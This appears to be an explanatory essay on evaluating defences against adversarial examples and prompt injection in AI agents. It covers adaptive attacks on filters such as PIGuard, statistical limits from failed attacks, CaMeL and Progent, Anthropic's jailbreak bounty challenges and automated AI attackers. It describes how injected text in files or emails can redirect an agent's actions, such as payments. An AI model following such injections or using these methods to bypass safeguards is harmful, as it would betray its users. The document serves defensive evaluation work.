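Giving attackers more power should not make them less successful, so a paper that reports otherwise has not found the best attack. Sabre's model, for example, did better under attack than without one. It is just as suspicious if attackers who have the whole model do worse than attackers who can only query it, or if being allowed to make larger changes doesn't help them. Some claims are plainly impossible. According to Carlini, the paper with the strange graph that IEEE Security and Privacy accepted in 2023 also claimed that attackers fail even if they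 can overwrite the central 90% of a picture of a digit, which contains nearly all of the digit.

Even careful researchers can test a defence with a weaker attack than they intended. Ma and colleagues tried telling their attack program why each attempt had failed and how the PIGuard filter had scored it, and its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think the feedback steered the program towards getting past the filter, which made its injections less persuasive to the agent. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to stick to a single technique. A reader should take the figure less favourable to the defence in each pair, and assume that a better attack could make it worse.

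Released code lets other people look for such faults. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied papers that proposed image defences and linked to code, but they could get the defences from only 46 to run. Most of the others still didn't run after a few hours' effort, because of outdated software or missing instructions. This doesn't mean their results were wrong. The code also has to stay unchanged long enough for somebody to test it. Carlini emailed Sabre's developers six times in six weeks to ask for the fix they said would stop his second attack.

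An evaluation of a defence should report how often it flags legitimate behaviour as well as how many attacks it stops. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that most published tests leave out false alarms, and that a defence which stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of legitimate behaviour is impractical. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, ten of which contain an injection. A filter with those rates would catch nine or ten of the injections and wrongly flag about 4,000 harmless documents. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 100.

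Usefulness can fall just as badly. In Ma and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 54.4% with the PIGuard filter. PIGuard stopped every attack in the static test, but fewer than 10% of those attacks had worked on the unprotected model. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of them with no defence, as GPT-5 Mini had in the 2025 tests.

Results that outsiders have reproduced come last only because they take the longest to get. The outsiders should have no stake in the result. For example, a defence called ROPE did very well in *AutoDojo*, but four of ROPE's five developers also worked on the benchmark. This means the result doesn't count as independent confirmation, though the overlap is no reason to think the result is wrong.

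### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose that testers attack an email assistant 300 times and never succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that an attempt succeeds at most about 1% of the time. (After $n$ failures and no successes, the limit is roughly $3/n$.)

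A 1% limit is less comforting if the attacker can keep trying. At exactly 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

To show that an attacker's chance of success in $k$ attempts is below $q$, the testers need to show that the chance per attempt is below about $q/k$, which takes about $3k/q$ failed attacks in a row. If the attacker gets 100 attempts and the company will accept a 1% risk, the testers need 30,000 failed attacks, whereas 300 would be enough if the attacker got only one attempt.

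Real attempts are seldom independent, so persistence can be less effective than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a programming assistant. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Presumably some scenarios were much harder than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones kept failing.

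The 1% limit has a worse problem, which is that it applies only to attempts like those the testers made. If $D$ is the distribution from which they drew their attempts and $B(f,x)$ means that input $x$ makes the system fail, they have shown that

$$P_{x \sim D}\big[B(f,x)\big] \le 0.01$$

An adaptive attacker searches for an input that works instead of drawing from $D$. Once the attacker finds one, the attack can succeed every time, even though the testers' statement about $D$ is still true. Another million attempts from $D$ would lower the limit without making it more relevant to this attacker.

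In Ma and colleagues' results, none of the 389 static attacks succeeded when PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini. If the attacks had been independent attempts, this would have put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.8%. The adaptive attack then succeeded in 28.0% of the same 389 cases, more than 35 times that limit. The limit was calculated correctly, but it didn't apply to the adaptive attack because the new injections were not a sample from the static collection.

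### What to ask of an attack

One verified success proves that an attack is possible, so an attack claim needs fewer questions. But they should be just as unfriendly.

Judging a claimed defence requires asking what access the attack assumes and who has it. *AutoDojo* makes fairly realistic assumptions. Many people can post a review or send a bill, and an attacker who redirects payments can tell that an injection worked when the money arrives. An attack that requires a nurse to know about 24,700 accesses to hospital records is far less realistic.

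A success rate also needs a baseline. For membership inference, the right baseline turned out to be word counting, and for a new attack on agents it is the simplest existing attack. *AutoDojo* succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, more than twice the 23.1% of the best earlier adaptive attack on the same budget. But the benchmark's old fixed template succeeded about 59% of the time, judging by the figures for the different kinds of request. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their attack sometimes does worse than the template, because they require it to produce something different. The new attack therefore adds little against an unprotected agent, and its value is in the tests of defences that had stopped the template.

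Finally, would ordinary security measures stop the attack? Damianakis and Psounis say that their own figures favour the attacker, because a real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks being caught with every failed attempt. A bank could limit payments to new recipients, ask the customer to confirm them and investigate the first complaint. If these measures would be enough, the attack is still real, but a company should probably pay for them before it pays for a more robust model.

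### Mathematical certificates

Defenders can also earn belief with a proof. The best-known method for large image classifiers is *randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed into a precise guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. Noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so a small change to the image can shift the vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, no change of total length less than

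$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the colour values. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99% of the votes, $R$ is about 0.58, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the researchers estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of overstating it. The statistical method is much like the one in the example of 300 attempts. It is sound here because the defender draws the noise after the attacker has submitted the image, so the attacker cannot choose the sample.

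On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2019 system could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against any change of length up to 0.5, however skilled the attacker is. In 2022, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr, who are both best known for breaking defences, raised this figure to 71%.

But the guarantee covers only very small changes. The change to the panda image, which moved every colour value by about one step out of 255, has a length of roughly 1.5, three times the limit. A version of the 2019 system with more noise covered changes up to 2.0, but it could guarantee only 19% of the images and classified only 44% of unaltered ones correctly. Adding a sticker or rotating the picture can easily exceed any of these limits. Text is harder still, because no simple measure of distance tracks meaning. Adding "not" to an instruction is a tiny change that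 reverses it. Certificates can be fully believed for the changes they cover, but most of the attacks that worry companies today are outside that range.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, limits what an injection can do even if it deceives a language model. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools and can only return pieces of data, such as a date or an address. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a policy before carrying it out. Because the program is written before the untrusted material is read, an email containing "forward everything to me" can't add a step to it.

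Untrusted content can still supply bad data. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the agent has to take the recipient's account number from that file, which an attacker may have written. A strict policy would block the payment or require the user's approval. Frequent approval requests make the agent less useful, and people who see many of them stop reading them.

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of their five models. They did not test it on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, because that would have required writing detailed policies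 for each set of tasks. In an earlier study that they cite, CaMeL let no attack through on AgentDyn but also completed no tasks, so that result is weak evidence that it can protect a working agent.

Some gaps would remain even with perfect policies. CaMeL doesn't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, since a summary is text and not an action. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, even if the user has pasted an attacker's text into it. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two ways private information can leak indirectly, for instance through whether the program stops with an error.

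Progent is a lighter defence of the same family. A language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use and how, and ordinary code enforces the rules. The model can also revise the rules as the agent works, and an attacker can target these revisions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports a June 2026 re-test that did so, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent.

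| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Office chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop in attack success from 4.2% with the standard attack to 2.6% with the adaptive one shows that the adaptive attack was weak, not that the defence is strong, because the adaptive attacker could have used the standard attack and done better. The researchers suspect that the disguise meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. The email and calendar tasks lower every average because no attack worked on them, even without a defence. Leaving them out gives averages of about 39% without the defence, and 6% (standard attack) and 4% (adaptive attack) with it.

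The results are preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and they come from a company, LaunchSafe, that builds its own security tools on the same principle. They average three runs on the same cases, which shows that the result is stable but doesn't make the sample larger. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to about 26%.

Ma and colleagues provide a partial check with a different attack and a stronger agent. Their attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, which is higher than LaunchSafe's figures but far below the rates strong attacks achieve against most filters and prompts. They found that Progent reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7% of their tasks, down from 46.7% for one model and 36.7% for the other. There is decent evidence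 that restrictions of this kind are hard to get past, though none of these tests used every attack that broke the twelve defences of 2025. Whether the agent can still do its job seems to depend mainly on how well the rules fit its tasks.

### Prizes for breaking a defence

A defence's developers would rather not break it, and paying outsiders to attack it addresses that problem. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical and similar weapons. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"), had language models generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them. The output filter checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off.

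In the first challenge, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. By its estimate, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built more practical filters. In the company's own test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the new filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

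Anthropic then opened the practical version to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. A reader who knew only about the first challenge might have credited the practical version with the prototype's clean record, so it matters which version the challengers attacked.

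In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. All these figures come from Anthropic, although the public could see and enter the 2025 contest.

Schneier argued in 1998 that contests of this sort are poor evidence, because their rules are often unfair, nobody knows how hard the participants tried, and the prizes rarely pay for an expert's time. Anthropic's challenges avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported the hours and attempts, and the second challenge had winners, which is good evidence that the participants were competent. The results support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, since participants spent nearly a thousand hours in total for each person who broke the 2025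 filters. They don't support a claim that nobody can break the filters, and they are weak evidence about someone who would rather keep a jailbreak than sell it for a few thousand dollars. The filters also don't cover subjects that the constitution doesn't forbid, and they weren't built to stop prompt injection.

(Carlini offers a smaller prize. He will buy dinner for anyone who beats him to breaking the next defence against adversarial examples at a top security conference.)

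### Letting AI systems do the testing

Expert attackers are scarce, so researchers have begun to use AI agents to attack defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives the code of an image defence and has to produce 1,000 altered pictures that fool it. The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 tidy ones from a teaching course. A defence counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy by more than half. In the early version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Newer models have since overtaken those in the study, so today's agents would probably break more than 37% of the real defences.

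*Claudini* (2026) had AI agents invent attack programs, starting from a library of 33 existing methods. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open filter from OpenAI, the best new program succeeded on 80% of the test requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, the best new program succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method, although the agents had developed it on other models. The MetaSecAlign attack only had to make the model print one particular word, which is easier than making it transfer money. It also required the model's weights, but those are public. *Claudini* proposes this kind of test as the minimum for any new defence.

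An automated attack on the defence would be a reasonable minimum test. The early *AutoAdvExBench* study put the cost at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which should make bad defences much easier to disbelieve. Developers could no longer say that a serious test takes too long, and reviewers who suspect a flaw could look for it instead of rejecting the paper on suspicion.

They help good defences less. Suppose a defence has a 50% chance of being sound, and an automated tester finds 37% of flaws and reports a false break in 1% of sound defences. If the tester fails to break the defence, the chance that it is sound rises only to about 61%. A tester that found 87% of flaws would raise it to 88%. (Some of the 51 real defences may be sound, in which case the agents found more than 37% of the flaws that were there.)

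Agents can also fail to break a defence for reasons unrelated to security. In the early study, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. A defence could therefore get a perfect score just because it was written for obsolete software.

Automated testers may share blind spots too. *Claudini*'s agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods, and most of their progress came from recombining what was in it, so they will tend to catch the kinds of flaw that people already know how to exploit. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains automated attackers, partly because human testing is so expensive, and uses their attacks to train more robust models. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's system settled on a narrow group of strategies when it trained against a single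 defender. They also cite an experiment in which training a model on two similar types of attack raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type from 25.7% to 30.7%. If every developer trains against the same public tester, passing it will gradually become as weak a sign of robustness as passing a static test set.

A defence is more credible than most defences today if it survives several different automated testers, run on a stated budget by people who didn't build the defence. This requires code that other people can run. Much of the code that failed in *AutoAdvExBench* did so because it was old, so a conference would find it easier to test a defence when its developers submit the paper than researchers would years later.
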